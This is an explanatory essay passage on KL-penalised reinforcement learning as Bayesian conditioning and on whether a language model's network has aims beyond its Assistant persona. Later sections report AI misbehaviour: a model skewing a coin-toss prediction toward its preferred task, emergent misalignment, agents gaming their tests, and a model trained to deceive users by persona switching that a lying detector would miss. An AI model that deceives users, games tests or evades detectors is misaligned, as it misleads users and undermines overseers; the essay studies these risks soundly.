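The persona selection model treats post-training as evidence about a character. For one common kind of reinforcement learning, this has an exact mathematical form. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model's probabilities move away from those of the base model. Training then tries to maximise

$$J(p)=\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)\;-\;\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

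where $p_0(x)$ is the base model's probability for response $x$, $p(x)$ is the trained model's, $r(x)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The second sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that appears in the pretraining loss. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy is

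$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, move the reward inside the logarithm, which gives

$$J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p^*(x)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The sum is another divergence, so $J$ is highest when that divergence is zero, which happens only when $p$ equals $p^*$.

The formula for $p^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model's probabilities as the starting point and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. Suppose there are three possible responses, with base probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and rewards of 1, 0 and −1:

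| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Reward 1 | Reward 0 | Reward −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.000000003 |

With a $\beta$ of 10, the trained model still mostly reproduces the base model's predictions. With a $\beta$ of 1, an extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by 2.7, so both the reward and the base probabilities matter. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the same point multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and the second response's higher probability under the base model has little effect. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever response has the highest reward.

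The same formula can describe the selection of a character. If the base model's responses come from a mixture of characters, the characters whose responses tend to earn more reward become more likely. But the formula also changes how likely each response is within a character, so if reward has enough weight, training can favour behaviour that no character in the training text would normally show. For example, one response might have a base probability of one in a million and a reward of 2, while another has a base probability of 0.2 and a reward of 1. If $\beta$ is 1, the best policy almost never gives the first. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the first is about 2,400 times as likely as the second.

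Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that maximising reward without the penalty ruins the variety and fluency of a model's text, while some methods that aim for a target distribution without maximising reward work well. Their account fit fine-tuning that only made a model less offensive, but it fits less well when developers use reinforcement to teach a model to solve problems that the base model hardly ever solves.

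The formula can't establish that a trained model is still a predictor, because it can describe almost any model. For any probabilities $p$ that allow the same responses as the base model, the reward $r(x)=\beta\log\,(p(x)/p_0(x))$ makes $p$ the best policy. Even a model that pursued one goal in every response would count as the base model conditioned on some evidence. Calling a model a conditioned predictor is informative only if the evidence is fairly weak or resembles a fact about the text, such as that a helpful person wrote it. The description therefore becomes less useful as reward gets more weight.

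A model can stay close to its base model even when the penalty is small or absent. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. The distance between the finished model's probabilities and the base model's is what matters.

### A neutral engine or another agent

Even if the Assistant is a character with aims, the network might have aims of its own. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary of the longer post, leaves open both this question and whether the theory will still fit future models. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, which wears the Assistant as a mask and could take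 it off to pursue goals that no human character has.

Their main argument for the neutral engine is that pretraining has already given the network characters that can pursue goals. Adapting one of these is probably an easier way to fit the post-training data than building a new agent from scratch, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb into wings and flippers. Post-training also mostly trains the model to do things that a helpful, knowledgeable person might do. Outside the chat format, post-trained models still tend to behave like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file.

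However, networks that start from random weights have learned to play chess and Go better than any person through reinforcement alone. These networks had no characters to draw on, so reinforcement can create goal-directed behaviour without drawing on a character. The more reinforcement developers use to train language models, the more opportunity it has to create such behaviour in them. Some features also appear only after post-training. In one study these made up less than 1% of the total, but even a few features could matter a great deal.

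The two views lead to different expectations in at least three kinds of test:

| Test | If the network is neutral | If the network has its own aims |
|---|---|---|
| Give it a different character | Preferences change with the character | Some preferences stay the same |
| Have it continue text in which the Assistant isn't speaking | No preferences, or traces of the Assistant's | Preferences that may differ from the Assistant's |
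| Suppress the features for a persona | The persona's aims disappear | Some goal-directed behaviour remains |

Experiments so far don't settle whether the network is neutral or has aims of its own. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measured which of 500 tasks Gemma 3 27B preferred with no persona and with each of fifteen personas, then used the results to select a set of personas whose preferences differed measurably from the Assistant's. If the network is neutral, preferences should change with the character. But they could also change if the network had aims of its own, as long as some other preferences stayed the same in every role.

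Marks and colleagues tried a version of the second test. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises to choose its next task by tossing a coin. Heads meant a probability problem, which Claude prefers, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The text stopped just before the result, while the user was still speaking. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the experiment, it consistently favoured the result that led to its preferred task, whereas its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

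The coin result is strong evidence that the finished model isn't purely a predictor. For a fair coin, even odds give the lowest possible average loss, 0.69 nats, while odds of 88 to 1 give about 2.25 nats. Post-training had made the model worse at predicting the coin by skewing its predictions toward the outcome that suited the Assistant. But because the preferences were the Assistant's own, the result doesn't reveal a second agent. The Assistant's traits may have affected how the model predicts other text. Training against harmful content could also have made the model avoid words that lead to a harmful request. Repeating the experiment with tasks that Claude finds merely tedious would help to separate these explanations. A preference that the Assistant never shows would be much better evidence of a separate agent.

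In the third kind of test, subtracting the toxic persona feature suppressed emergent misalignment, which suggests that the malice belonged to a character. But the misalignment came from a brief, narrow fine-tuning run. Repeating the subtraction on an agent that had learned to game its tests over a long period of reinforcement would be more informative.

Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate case that all three tests could miss. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play a character who knows the results and lies about them. Or it might switch, whenever the subject comes up, from a well-informed character to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case neither character lies, but the user is still deceived because a simple mechanism chooses between them. A detector that had learned to recognise lying characters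 would probably catch the first model and miss the second.
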